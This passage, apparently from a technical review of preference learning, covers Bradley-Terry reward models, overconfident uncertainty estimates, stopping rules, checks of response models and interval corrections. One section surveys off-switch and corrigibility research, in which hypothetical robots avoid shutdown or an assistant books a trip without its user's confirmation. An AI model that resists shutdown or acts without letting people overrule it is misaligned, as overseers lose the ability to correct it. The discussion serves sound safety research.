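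A judge's biases are harder to balance, so Du and colleagues' method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, searches for the best set of comparisons. It prioritizes errors in the reward that would change how a language model trained on that reward behaves. They tested it on archived comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two language models. The test covered 17 judges, 15 combinations of human and judge answers, and 15 ways of splitting the data. Regret is the loss from training on the estimated reward instead of a reference reward.

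| How the method chose comparisons | Mean regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No new comparisons | 8.86 | 57.8% |
| Pairs the model was least sure about | 13.42 | 57.1% |
| At random | 4.88 | 58.2% |
| D-optimal design | 2.45 | 58.2% |
| Matched design that ignores the overlap | 2.81 | 58.2% |
| Nuisance-adjusted design | 1.99 | 58.3% |

The matched design and the nuisance-adjusted design used the same final estimate, including the correction for bias, and differed only in which comparisons they selected. The nuisance-adjusted design had 29.1% lower mean regret and did better in 14 of the 15 splits. Picking the least certain pairs led to higher regret than collecting no new answers.

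This is the most direct test of a robust design on real preference data, but the benefit depends on the measure. The two designs' accuracy in predicting human choices differed by less than 0.1 percentage points. The reference reward was itself a model fitted to other human answers, so low regret means close agreement with that model. The study did not measure coverage.

The method also has to learn which features describe the judge's bias, and mistakes at that stage can reverse the ranking of the designs. If n is the number of new answers and m the number of past ones used to learn the bias features, the expected loss is approximately

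Φ/n + C/m

where Φ measures ordinary sampling error and C measures how sensitive the design is to mistakes in the bias features. Nuisance-adjusted design has the lowest Φ but may have a higher C. In a simulation with 960 new judge answers and 960 human ones, the matched design did better when past data were scarce. The two were about equal when there was one past comparison for each new judge answer, and nuisance-adjusted design did better with two. The Chatbot Arena test had 8,575 past comparisons and at most 1,024 new judge answers, so it was well into the range where the method should work.

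### When to stop asking

A common rule is to stop once one hypothesis reaches a posterior probability of 95%. If the response model overcounts the answers, the assistant stops too soon. Suppose the assistant assumes a β of 1, so that it stops when one plan leads by three answers. It asks about three nearly identical pairs of trips, and the user makes up her mind once and repeats her choice. The assistant stops with a calculated probability of 95%, but her one decision justifies only 73%.

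The rule also stops for users who have no preference. The lead reaches three after nine questions on average with an indifferent user and after about six with a user who has a preference, so session length is weak evidence of whether a user has one. One solution is to include indifference as a third hypothesis. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely and the user chooses the faster plan three times in a row, the probability that she prefers it is 73%, and the assistant keeps asking.

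A threshold of 95% is arbitrary, because the confidence an assistant needs depends on what it gains by being right and loses by being wrong. Suppose booking the right plan gains 1 and booking the wrong one loses 3. Booking is then worthwhile only if the assistant is more than 75% confident. After the 6–4 split, the assistant that assumed too high a β would book, because it reported 98% confidence when it should have reported 73%.

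At the stated confidence: 0.982 × 1 − 0.018 × 3 = 0.93

At the correct confidence: 0.731 × 1 − 0.269 × 3 = −0.08

The assistant expects a good result from a booking that loses a little on average.

The harm from overconfidence depends on what else the assistant can do. If it can only book or do nothing, the harm is small, because most of its bookings are sensible even at the correct confidence. Averaged over all the possible splits of ten answers, it gains 0.29 per session instead of 0.32. The harm is larger if the assistant can also ask the user to confirm, where each interruption reduces its gain by 0.1 and it does nothing if she declines. With the correct β, it would ask whenever its confidence was below 97% and would gain 0.68 per session. The overconfident assistant asks only after a 5–5 split and gains 0.37, so most of the harm comes from asking too rarely.

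If the assistant doesn't know β, it can calculate the best action under several plausible values and stop asking only when the best action is the same for all of them. With a β of 2, a lead of one answer is enough to justify booking, but with a β of 0.5 it takes a lead of three. Waiting for a lead of three takes a few more questions, but it keeps the assistant from booking at an expected loss after a 6–4 split. Stopping when no remaining question has a high expected information gain doesn't prevent this mistake, because the expected gain is calculated from the same response model as the assistant's confidence.

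### Letting a person overrule the estimate

Whether a system should ask for confirmation is part of a larger question in AI safety, which is whether an AI system has a reason to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth 0.

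If the person never makes mistakes, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because she stops the robot only when U is negative. If she does make mistakes, and the robot's belief about U is a normal curve with mean m and standard deviation s, then

gain from waiting = s² × the average slope of her response − |m| × the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess

The slope is how quickly her probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random.

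The robot's estimate of the gain from waiting for the person depends on its stated uncertainty, so overconfidence can make waiting look worse than acting immediately. Suppose the person has a β of 1 and the robot expects the action to be worth 1. If the standard deviation is 2, waiting is better by about 0.2. If overcounted answers have reduced it to 0.5, waiting appears worse by about 0.2, and the robot acts without her.

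The travel assistant makes the same mistake after a 6–4 split, even when asking is free. Suppose the user's confirmations are as noisy as her other answers, with a β of 0.5, but the assistant still assumes a β of 2. It calculates a value of 0.93 for booking and 0.86 for asking, so it books. The correct values are −0.08 and 0.31. Assuming too high a β makes the assistant trust her veto more, which raises the confidence it needs to book without asking from 87% to 96%, but its stated confidence rises by more, from 73% to 98%.

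Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies isn't a good solution either. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. They conclude that an overconfident agent will be difficult to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that, like a preference estimator, learns a person's preferences from what she communicates. It proves that if she can make mistakes, the robot will keep its off switch only if its estimate includes some uncertainty. A reward model that gives a single best value doesn't meet this condition.

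Even good uncertainty estimates may not be enough to make a robot accept being switched off if it knows things the person doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a robot with private information sometimes avoids being switched off even though the person is perfectly rational.

### When the robot's model is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, argue that complete obedience is not ideal, since a robot with a correct model can do better than one that always follows a fallible person's orders. They also show that assuming the wrong β doesn't change the actions of a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, the reward that best fits the orders, because the error only rescales that estimate. If the robot also uses a prior, a wrong β can change its actions.

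Missing features are more harmful than extra ones. Suppose a traveller keeps rejecting cheap hotels because they have no lift, and the assistant's model has no feature for lifts. Her rejections look like mistakes, so the assistant overrules them. In the simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary, which did much less harm.

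Milli and colleagues suggest a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led it to do as the person asked. This should nearly always be true if the robot's features are complete, so if it often isn't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, robots with this test did better when features were missing and no worse when none were. The test wouldn't catch a user who taps left when the faster plan is always on the left.

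Carey (2017) raises a deeper objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which is that the results about off switches assume the robot's posterior is right. In his example, one action is worth 2 − 52θ to a person and another is worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the first action's value as 2 + 52θ. It takes that action whatever the person orders, and when θ is 1 she loses 50. That loss happens in only 5% of cases, but it brings her average result down to −1.05 at best. An off switch that the robot can choose to ignore doesn't help, because the faulty robot always calculates a positive reward for carrying on.

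This robot has the correct prior for θ and is uncertain about θ, but it treats a wrong formula for the reward as certain. A preference estimator makes the same mistake if it averages carefully over the weights but treats the wrong response model as certain.

Carey therefore argues for a shutdown command that works even if the rest of the system is wrong, for instance through one small, verified piece of code. If the robot always obeys the command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. He acknowledges that this fails if the robot can find a way around the switch, and that rewarding it for accepting shutdown creates other problems. A robot that always obeys will also carry out the person's mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

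For the travel assistant, the equivalent rule is to always ask before booking, however confident it is. If the user's confirmations are reliable and each subtracts 0.1 from the gain, this rule yields 0.68 per session, almost exactly as much as an assistant with the correct β and far more than the overconfident assistant's 0.37. If confirmations subtract nothing but are as noisy as her other answers, the rule yields 0.36, compared with 0.43 for the correct β and 0.30 for the overconfident assistant. The rule does better than the overconfident assistant in both cases, and it doesn't depend on β.

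## Checking the response model against the answers

Asking before every booking limits the harm from a wrong response model but doesn't show what is wrong with the model. To find that out, the assistant can ask questions for which the model makes definite predictions, then compare those predictions with the answers. Most of these checks need more answers than one traveller would give, so a developer would usually run them on a group of volunteers first.

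### Repeating questions

The assistant asks the user about the same pair of plans twice, some days apart, and counts how often she changes her answer. If she picks one plan with probability p and her two answers are independent, she changes her answer with probability 2p(1 − p). For plans one unit of reward apart and a β of 1, this probability is 39%.

Suppose she changes her answer on only two of 20 such pairs. If the model were right, there would be only about a 0.4% chance of her changing two or fewer. She may be more reliable than the model assumes, or she may have lasting opinions about particular trips that the model's features leave out, like the fondness for a hotel garden. Her answers about different trips can distinguish the two explanations. A reliable user follows the features closely from one trip to the next, while a user with lasting opinions gives consistent answers about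 the same trip but often departs from the features.

Repeating questions can also reveal a habit of tapping left, provided the assistant swaps the sides. An indifferent user who taps left 73% of the time will pick the left option in about 29 of 40 answers. Without that habit, she would pick left at least 29 times only 0.3% of the time, assuming the assistant put each plan on each side equally often. Repetition doesn't reveal a bias that stays the same whatever the layout, such as the traveller's tendency to undervalue the railcard's later savings.

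Using repetition to filter answers is risky. Shen and colleagues had simulated users judge each pair in both orders and kept only the choices that agreed. This cancels out any habit of favouring one position, but it also makes the remaining answers look more reliable. If someone picks A 73% of the time, then when two of their independent answers agree, both are A 88% of the time, exactly as if their β had doubled. This does little harm in Shen and colleagues' method, which estimates the noise level from the same filtered answers. But a β measured on filtered answers would be twice as high as it should be for ordinary ones.

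### Easy questions

To measure lapses, the assistant needs questions that are easy whatever the user's weights are. It could offer two trips that differ only in price, with one far more expensive. If the price gap amounts to a reward difference of 8, users who aren't lapsing will almost never choose the more expensive trip.

The simplest rule is to treat any mistake as a sign of lapses. This rule misses the lapsing respondent only if she gets all n such questions right, which has probability 0.9497ⁿ. That probability first falls below 5% at n = 59. With 59 questions, the rule wrongly flags someone who never lapses about 2% of the time. If the questions are harder, many more are needed. The last column of the table gives the number that keeps both error rates at or below about 5%.

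| Reward difference | Mistakes without lapses | Mistakes with 10% lapses | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 59 |
| 4 | 1.8% | 6.6% | 176 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% | about 880 |

At a difference of 8, one mistake favours lapses over no lapses by 150 to 1, but a correct answer favours no lapses by only 1.05 to 1. Twenty correct answers in a row therefore favour no lapses by less than 3 to 1. Even with 59 questions, if the user makes three mistakes, the 95% confidence interval for her lapse rate runs from about 2% to 28%.

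Few travellers would sit through 59 pointless questions, but a developer could ask 59 users one each. This measures only the average lapse rate, which would be the same whether everyone lapses on a tenth of questions or a tenth of the users answer everything at random. People may also recognise an easy question as a test and concentrate harder, or lapse more as they tire, so the developer should spread the easy questions through the session.

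### Predicted and observed choices

The assistant can also set aside the answers to some randomly chosen questions, fit the model to the rest, and compare the model's predictions with those answers. The questions have to be random because adaptively chosen ones all have about the same difficulty, and even a wrong model can perfectly fit answers at one level of difficulty.

The assistant should compare the response model with the answers separately for easy and hard questions. Suppose the assistant has settled on a weight of 0.74 for the lapsing respondent after a long adaptive session, and then tests four differences in duration equally often.

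| Difference in hours | Predicted choice of the faster plan | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.7% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 81.5% | 84.3% |
| 4 | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 95.0% |
| Average | 86.0% | 85.9% |

The averages are almost the same because the model's errors cancel out. The individual rows show the problem, but some need far more data than others to do so. She makes about three mistakes in 60 eight-hour questions, while the model predicts one mistake in about 370 such questions. On one-hour questions, the gap would take about 860 answers to reach two standard errors. The comparison also can't detect any habit that carries over to the random questions.

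### Cycles and extra options

Bradley-Terry rewards can't reproduce a preference cycle, but a single cycle in someone's answers is weak evidence against the model. If a user values three trips equally and compares each pair once, her answers will form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance.

A better test is to count the cycles in each direction. The probability of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is the product of three choice probabilities, and so is the probability of the reverse. Under Bradley-Terry, the ratio of the two products is

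exp(β × [(r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A)]) = exp(0) = 1

so both directions are equally likely, whatever the rewards or β. The three friends who disagreed about the beach, the mountains and the city fail this test clearly. If a randomly chosen friend answers each question, 30% of rounds form a cycle in one direction and 4% in the other. If one friend answers all three questions in a round, no cycles appear, which shows that the cycles come from pooling.

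The test is much worse at detecting lapses. When the lapsing respondent compares three options two units apart, only 7% of her rounds form a cycle. Cycles in one direction are twice as common as cycles in the other, but it would take about 500 rounds to notice the difference. The test also can't detect consistent distortions. For example, a short-sighted traveller can rank every option consistently, but in a different order from her true rewards.

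To test the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the assistant asks some users about A and B alone and others about A, B and an extra option. If independence holds, the odds of choosing A over B should be the same in both groups. For the traveller offered a near-copy of the mountain cabin, the odds rise from 1:1 to 2:1. With about 83 answers to each version, that change is twice its standard error. An unrelated extra option might leave the odds unchanged, so the developer should test the kinds of options the assistant will offer together. If the odds do change, the test doesn't show which set of options reveals the user's preference.

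### Refitting with a different noise assumption

Another check, which needs no new answers, is to refit the model with a different assumption about noise and compare the estimates. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, estimated people's risk aversion from an existing set of choices between gambles. They fitted the standard model, which adds noise to expected utility, once with the same noise level for everyone and once with a separate level for each person. The two sets of estimates differed greatly. With a shared noise level, the estimates fell in a narrow range, because the size of utility differences depends on risk aversion and any one noise level suits only some people. The estimates with separate noise levels mostly agreed with those from other models.

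A large shift after refitting shows that an estimate depends on the noise assumption, but a small shift is weaker evidence that the model is right. Keffert and Schweizer also tried a model that adds noise to certainty equivalents, the sure amounts that people value as much as the gambles. That model's two sets of estimates agreed well, even though the likelihood could have several peaks.

Several peaks can arise because very different attitudes to risk sometimes lead to the same choices. Suppose two gambles have the same average and the same worst outcome, but one has more variable high payouts. A person who cares only about averages is indifferent between them. An extremely cautious person who looks only at the worst outcome is nearly indifferent too. A moderately cautious person prefers the steadier gamble. If someone chooses each gamble half the time, we can't use the model to tell whether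 she is very cautious or not cautious at all.

### Testing coverage by simulation

Testing intervals directly requires knowing the true preferences, so developers usually have to simulate the users. With 1,000 simulated users, the share of intervals that contain the true weight estimates the coverage to within about 1.4 percentage points.

The result depends on how the simulated users answer. In the next table, every user has a true weight of 1 on an hour and answers one-hour questions. The estimator always assumes a plain Bradley-Terry model with a β of 1.

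| How the simulated user answers | Coverage of 95% intervals, 100 answers | Coverage, 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the assumed model | 95% | 95% |
| Answers at random on a tenth of questions | 91% | 35% |
| Taps left on a tenth of questions, with the faster plan always on the left | 91% | 23% |
| Repeats her first answer throughout each sitting of ten questions | 53% | 48% |

The first row tests only the mathematics and the code. The other rows show how much a particular fault would harm the estimates if people had it, but only data from people can show whether they do.

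B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark for systems that learn from preferences, was an early attempt to simulate less ideal users. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) describe its simulated teachers: some made mistakes, some skipped comparisons between very similar or very different clips, and some gave more weight to what they had seen most recently. Lindner and El-Assady considered the benchmark a promising step but noted that it used neither human data nor the research on cognitive biases. Chan and colleagues simulated biases that were more closely linked to psychology, but they too chose the strength of each bias themselves.

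Recent methods still rely heavily on simulated answers. Shen and colleagues' nearly correct coverage, for instance, belongs in the first row of the table. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, track the uncertainty of a neural network reward model as answers arrive. On simulated control tasks, their method was at least as well calibrated as four other Bayesian methods. The annotator can be a person or a program that applies the task's own reward, and good calibration with the program is weak evidence of good calibration with people.

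Passing a test of rankings doesn't guarantee good intervals either. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, replaced 30% of simulated answers with random choices and found little effect on the ranking at moderate noise levels. If the user in the table answered at random that often, the assistant would still find that she prefers the faster plan. But after 100 answers, its 95% interval for her weight would contain the true value only about 65% of the time.

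### Adaptive questions can inflate the check itself

Researchers in educational assessment found that adaptive questioning can distort the very statistic that is supposed to show whether an estimate is trustworthy. In comparative judgement, examiners see pairs of essays and say which is better, and a Bradley-Terry model turns their answers into a score for each essay. The usual measure of quality is the scale separation reliability:

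reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared standard error) / variance of the scores

A reliability of 0.95 should mean that 95% of the variation in the scores reflects real differences and the rest is error. But both amounts are estimated using the fitted model, so anything that spreads the scores too widely also raises the reliability.

Adaptive comparative judgement pairs essays with similar provisional scores, because close comparisons are more informative. In an early project at Goldsmiths, University of London, 28 judges used it to assess 357 design portfolios, comparing less than 6% of the possible pairs. Kimbell (2021), in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, reports a standard deviation of almost 3 for the scores, a typical error of 0.67 and a reliability of 0.95.

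Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing could produce a reliability above 0.8 from random data. The correct value was zero, because there were no real differences to measure.

Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, attribute the inflation to pairing essays based on a few unreliable early answers. Suppose an essay wins its first comparisons by luck. The system then pairs it with other early winners, so it has few chances to lose to an essay with a low score. If it wins three of its next four comparisons against essays with a score of 2, those results alone suggest a score of about 3.1, whereas the same results against average essays would suggest 1.1. If the answers are random, the early winners are no better than average, but the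 system still uses their high scores to estimate the essay's score.

A trial with real essays found the same problem. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, describe a 2018 study by Bramley and Vitello in which experienced examiners judged 150 English essays written for a school exam. One group compared adaptively chosen pairs, with about 14 judgements per essay, and another compared random pairs, with about 13. Reliability was 0.97 with adaptive pairs and 0.72 with random ones. But the scores from random pairs better predicted the pupils' results in other English assessments. Benton and Gallacher conclude that the adaptive figure is biased upwards, since such a large improvement in reliability should have improved the predictions too.

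Having a second group of judges score the same work can also expose the inflation. If both groups judge the same quality with a reliability of 0.95, their scores should correlate at about 0.95. Kimbell reports a correlation of only 0.64 between two panels judging International Baccalaureate essays, despite a reported reliability of 0.95. Some of the gap may come from the panels disagreeing about what makes a good essay. In two studies of mathematics work, the correlations were 0.86 and 0.87 and the reported reliability was about 0.9, so the inflation isn't equally serious everywhere.

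This bias can occur even when the response model is correct. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) reports simulations in which the judges followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Each simulated assessment compared 100 items over 20 rounds, pairing them either randomly or adaptively, by matching items that had won about equally often. Hamilton and Tawn tested four penalties, which pull extreme scores towards the average. All four greatly reduced the bias with random pairs, but only one worked with adaptive pairs.

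The most widely used penalty fails because it depends on an item's share of wins. With its usual setting, it adds 0.3 × (1 − 2 × share of wins) to the item's number of wins. A strong essay that would beat 90% of the others loses 0.24 of a win if its opponents are random. If its opponents are equally strong, it wins half its comparisons and the penalty is zero. The penalty that worked uses the item's average predicted chance of beating each of the others, so it still subtracts 0.24. A Bayesian posterior with a suitable prior also shrinks extreme scores, whatever pairs the system chose.

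According to Hamilton and Tawn, these findings led one assessment company to make its pairing less adaptive and another to stop investigating an adaptive scheme. Kimbell describes a 2018 proposal to keep paired items at least 1.5 units apart, instead of 0.67, and not to trust the reliability figure until after 15 rounds. Bramley accepted this but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth the trouble when random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower. Verhavert and colleagues instead compare each new essay with a set of essays whose scores are already fixed, so that chance early results can't exaggerate the spread of scores.

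Jayasinghe and colleagues have since proposed a reliability measure based on the posterior. In their simulations, it rose with the accuracy of the ranking. One of their methods chooses the comparisons expected to raise reliability the most. This gave better rankings at the highest noise levels, but a statistic isn't an independent check if the questions were selected to raise it. A second set of answers to randomly chosen questions would be a more convincing check.

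### What no check of behaviour can show

All these checks compare behaviour with predictions of behaviour. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such comparisons can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into actions. For any reward, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour observed.

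A traveller who usually picks the faster plan may value time, value money but choose badly, or value neither and act out of habit. If each explanation fully specifies how she would answer any question, all three can make the same predictions, in which case no check against her answers can distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that some absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are about as simple as any can be, so simplicity is not a reliable way to choose between explanations. One absurd explanation is that she wants to do exactly what she does, which requires only a description of her behaviour. Another is that she wants the opposite and always fails, which is hardly longer. A realistic account of her goals, short-sightedness and limited attention may well be more complicated than either.

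Their own reply is that estimators need normative assumptions, or assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which can't come from observation alone. The easy-question check already makes one, because it treats choosing the more expensive of two identical trips as a lapse, although someone might enjoy paying more. Keffert and Schweizer note that standard choice models separate preferences, which a policymaker should try to satisfy, from errors, which the policymaker should ignore. They say this separation "comes for free", but it does so only because the models assume it.

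Another reply is to observe people pursuing known rewards, as in Ghosal and colleagues' calibration, and learn their mistakes from that. This works if people pursue an assigned goal the same way they pursue their own. Lindner and El-Assady say that attempts to learn human biases from data have had mixed results.

The assistant can also gather other evidence by asking the traveller what she believes about the bus, letting her correct a written summary of her preferences, or checking whether she is pleased with the trip afterwards. Statements and complaints are behaviour too, so the proof also covers them. But if she also asks for faster trips, gives good reasons for wanting them and complains about delays, it becomes much harder to believe that she values money and chooses badly, because she would have to be wrong about her own wishes in all these ways at once.

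The difficult cases are those where such evidence conflicts. The traveller who turns down the railcard may be glad today that she kept her money but regret the decision in six months. More observations can make both reactions easier to predict, but somebody still has to decide which one shows what she wants.

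## Correcting the stated uncertainty

Once a check finds a fault, the estimator can widen the interval, move the estimate, or do both. In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated cases that need both, with five language model judges comparing replies from eight candidate models. The judges favour the reply they see first, longer replies and models from their own family, and they tend to err in the same direction on the same prompt. When the fitted model had terms for these biases and its 95% intervals allowed for the shared errors, the intervals contained the true value 94–95% of the time. When the intervals treated every judgment as independent, this coverage was 83–84%. When they allowed for the shared errors but the model left out the biases, coverage was 55% with 1,000 judgments and 36% with 10,000.

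### Widening the interval when answers are correlated

Suppose a developer asks ten volunteers to choose between a faster plan and a cheaper one ten times each, always with the same trade-off. They pick the faster plan in 70 of the 100 answers. With β = 1, the Bradley-Terry model gives a reward difference of 0.85 and a standard error of 0.22. But the individual volunteers pick the faster plan 10, 10, 10, 9, 7, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2 times. These counts would rarely vary this much if the answers were independent. The correlation between two answers from the same person is about 0.3.

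A cluster-robust interval takes the scatter from people instead of single answers:

1. Fit the model as usual and add up its curvature over all the answers. Here that is 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21.
2. For each person, add up the observed answers minus the predicted ones. Someone who picked the faster plan k times in ten gets k − 7, so the totals run from 3 down to −5.
3. Square the totals, add them, and multiply by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of people. This gives 70 × 10/9 = 77.8.
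4. Divide the square root of the result by the curvature. The standard error is 8.82/21 = 0.42.

With several weights, each person's total is a vector, and the calculation becomes the sandwich variance with people in place of answers. For groups of equal size there is also a shortcut. If each person gives m answers with correlation ρ, the interval should be wider by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ) = √(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 1.9

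The uncorrected 95% interval extends only about one true standard error on either side of the estimate, so it covers the target about 69% of the time.

An ordinary sandwich estimator would have left the standard error at 0.22, because it squares the errors answer by answer, which gives 21 in step 3 instead of 77.8. To correct the standard error, the developer has to know which answers belong together.

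Ten people are also too few to measure the scatter well. The usual remedy is to multiply the standard error by 2.26 instead of 1.96, using the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom. The interval then runs from −0.1 to 1.8, compared with 0.4 to 1.3 uncorrected, so the developer can no longer rule out that the group is indifferent.

More answers from the same volunteers would barely reduce the uncertainty. Their 100 answers give about as much information as 27 independent ones. With 200 answers that would rise to 30, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to 33. Asking 100 people one question each would give 100 independent answers.

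A travel assistant with a single user can group her answers by session. This accounts for moods that last an afternoon, but not for a habit she brings to every session.

### Giving every answer less weight

A tempered posterior widens the interval by counting each answer as a fraction of an answer:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^ω

Barlas and colleagues used the same formula for their simulated choices between baskets of goods. For the ten volunteers, setting ω = 1/3.7 = 0.27 makes the interval 1.9 times wider, as does using the cluster-robust standard error.

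With a flat prior, giving the answers less weight doesn't change the estimate. With an informative prior, it moves the estimate towards the prior, but not necessarily towards the truth. For example, if the prior is centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the estimate is 0.81 at full weight and 0.72 at ω = 0.27.

A single ω cannot correct every parameter's interval. Suppose the interval for time should be 1.9 times wider because people differ in how much they value time, but the interval for money is already right because they all value money equally.

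| ω | Coverage for time | Coverage for money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 99.4% |
| 0.27 | 95% | 99.98% |

Jewson describes methods that adjust the shape of the log-likelihood instead, so that the posterior matches the sandwich for all parameters at once.

Choosing ω is harder when nobody knows why the answers are correlated. Some methods pick the value that gives correct coverage in resampled data, and others pick the value that best predicts held-out data. As *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) notes, these methods reflect different goals, so they may give different values.

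*Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026) compares five ways of choosing the weight given to the data in linear regressions, including one that omitted a relevant variable. Under two methods, the weight settled at a constant as the data grew. Under Bayesian cross-validation with the variable missing, it fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, so ten times as many observations counted for no more in total. Some methods also chose an infinite weight in a fixed share of runs. This collapses the posterior onto the best-fitting value and leaves no stated uncertainty, even though the methods are meant to prevent overconfidence. The paper also proves that if the weight falls at a rate of 1/√n or faster, the centre of the posterior no longer follows the best-fitting estimate closely enough for the usual theory to hold.

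Another proposal is to choose the weight by simulating data from the posterior and checking whether they resemble the real data. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that this cannot work in the standard linear model with normal noise. If the noise level is known, the check gives the same p-value for every weight.

A developer who knows which person gave each answer should therefore start with the cluster-robust interval. Tempering is more useful when a prior matters, and the developer can then use the clusters to set ω.

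### Intervals that stop shrinking

Sandwich intervals keep narrowing around the pseudo-true value as answers accumulate, and so do tempered ones with a fixed weight. In July 2026, two physicists proposed an interval that stops. Nachman and Thaler (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Likelihood*, divide the usual test statistic by a measure of how badly the model fits:

T(w) = 2 × [log-likelihood at the best fit − log-likelihood at w] / γ

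γ = χ² / degrees of freedom, or 1 if that is larger

For preference data, χ² could compare observed and predicted choices at each level of difficulty. If the model is right, γ is close to 1 and the interval is the usual one. If the model is wrong, the numerator and γ both eventually grow in proportion to the number of answers, so their ratio stops growing and the interval reaches a minimum width.

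In one test, Nachman and Thaler estimated a physical constant from simulated particle collisions, using a model with two wrong settings. The true value was 0.160, but the estimate settled near 0.156. The ordinary interval narrowed around the wrong value, while the well-tempered interval still contained the true one because it was calculated as if there were only about 480 observations instead of 25,000.

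The lapsing respondent is a harder case. Suppose half her questions are about one-hour differences and half about four-hour differences, so that her estimated weight settles at 0.70 instead of the true value of 1. After 10,000 answers, the ordinary 95% interval runs from about 0.68 to 0.73. The well-tempered interval stops shrinking at about 0.53 to 0.88, as if she had given only about 230 answers. This interval describes what the assistant knows much better, but it still excludes the true weight. Its minimum width depends on how visible the misfit is, which can differ greatly from how far the estimate is from the truth.

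The method has no effect when a wrong model fits perfectly, which happens when all her questions are equally difficult. γ then stays near 1, and the interval shrinks around the wrong value as before.

Nachman and Thaler tested their method on a normal distribution and on simulated collisions, and Ray and colleagues ran their experiments on regression. Neither study used preference data, so it is still unknown how well these corrections would work on people's answers. A useful first test would be to ask people to pursue known rewards, as Ghosal and colleagues did, and count how often the corrected intervals contain those rewards.

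### Richer models that move the estimate

An estimate moves towards the truth only if the response model describes the respondent's errors. For the lapsing respondent, adding the 10% lapse rate that Christiano and colleagues assumed makes the estimate correct, because 10% happens to be the true rate. The lapse rate also limits the influence of any one mistake, because a wrong answer now lowers the log-likelihood by at most 3 units, however easy the question.

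Accounting for lapses widens the interval, even though the lapse rate is known. The standard error rises by 17% with one-hour questions and nearly quadruples with four-hour questions. She gets 6.6% of the four-hour questions wrong, and about three quarters of these mistakes are lapses, which contain no information about her weight. The plain model gave a narrower interval because it treated all the mistakes as informative.

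Assuming a lapse rate that is too low still helps. If the model assumes 5% when the true rate is 10%, the estimate from four-hour questions rises from 0.66 to 0.77. Assuming a rate that is too high can be worse than assuming none. If the user never lapses and the model assumes 10%, one-hour questions give an estimate of 1.13. Four-hour questions give no finite estimate, because the user picks the faster plan 98% of the time and the model allows at most 95%. Estimating the lapse rate avoids this problem but requires both easy and moderately hard questions.

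A more flexible repair is to learn the link function, the curve that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry rule as a special case of a model that gives each reply a distribution of possible quality scores. Changing that distribution changes the curve, just as changing the distribution of random errors in people's impressions does.

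A learned curve can reproduce lapses without a separate term for them, but it is harder to identify. The respondent in the earlier example values an hour at $20, but her answers about one-hour and $80 differences gave an estimate of $27. If the curve can be any rising one, those answers show only that an hour is worth less than $80 to her. Adding questions about $20 differences would show the exact value. She would pick the cheaper plan 70.8% of the time, the same share as for one hour, so an hour must be worth $20 to her whatever the curve's shape. This assumes the same curve applies to time and money.

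A model with person-level effects gives each person their own reward difference and estimates the distribution of those differences. If the ten volunteers' reward differences follow a normal distribution, an average share of 70% and a correlation of 0.3 imply that a typical person prefers the faster plan by about 1.2 units, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. About 22% of people in this distribution would prefer the cheaper plan, which a single reward for the whole group cannot show. The cluster-robust interval was the right width for the pooled estimate of 0.85, but that estimate understates a typical person's preference.

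The standard error of the typical preference is at least 0.6, compared with 0.42 for the pooled one, because ten people are too few to show much about how people vary. With only one answer per person, the developer couldn't tell differences in people's preferences from noise in their answers.

Order effects need their own term too. Suppose a user taps left 73% of the time when indifferent, and the assistant shows each plan equally often on each side. This stops her habit from favouring either plan, but it does not restore the size of her preferences. *OSCAR* derives the shrinkage for close questions:

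estimated weight ≈ true weight × (1 − D²)

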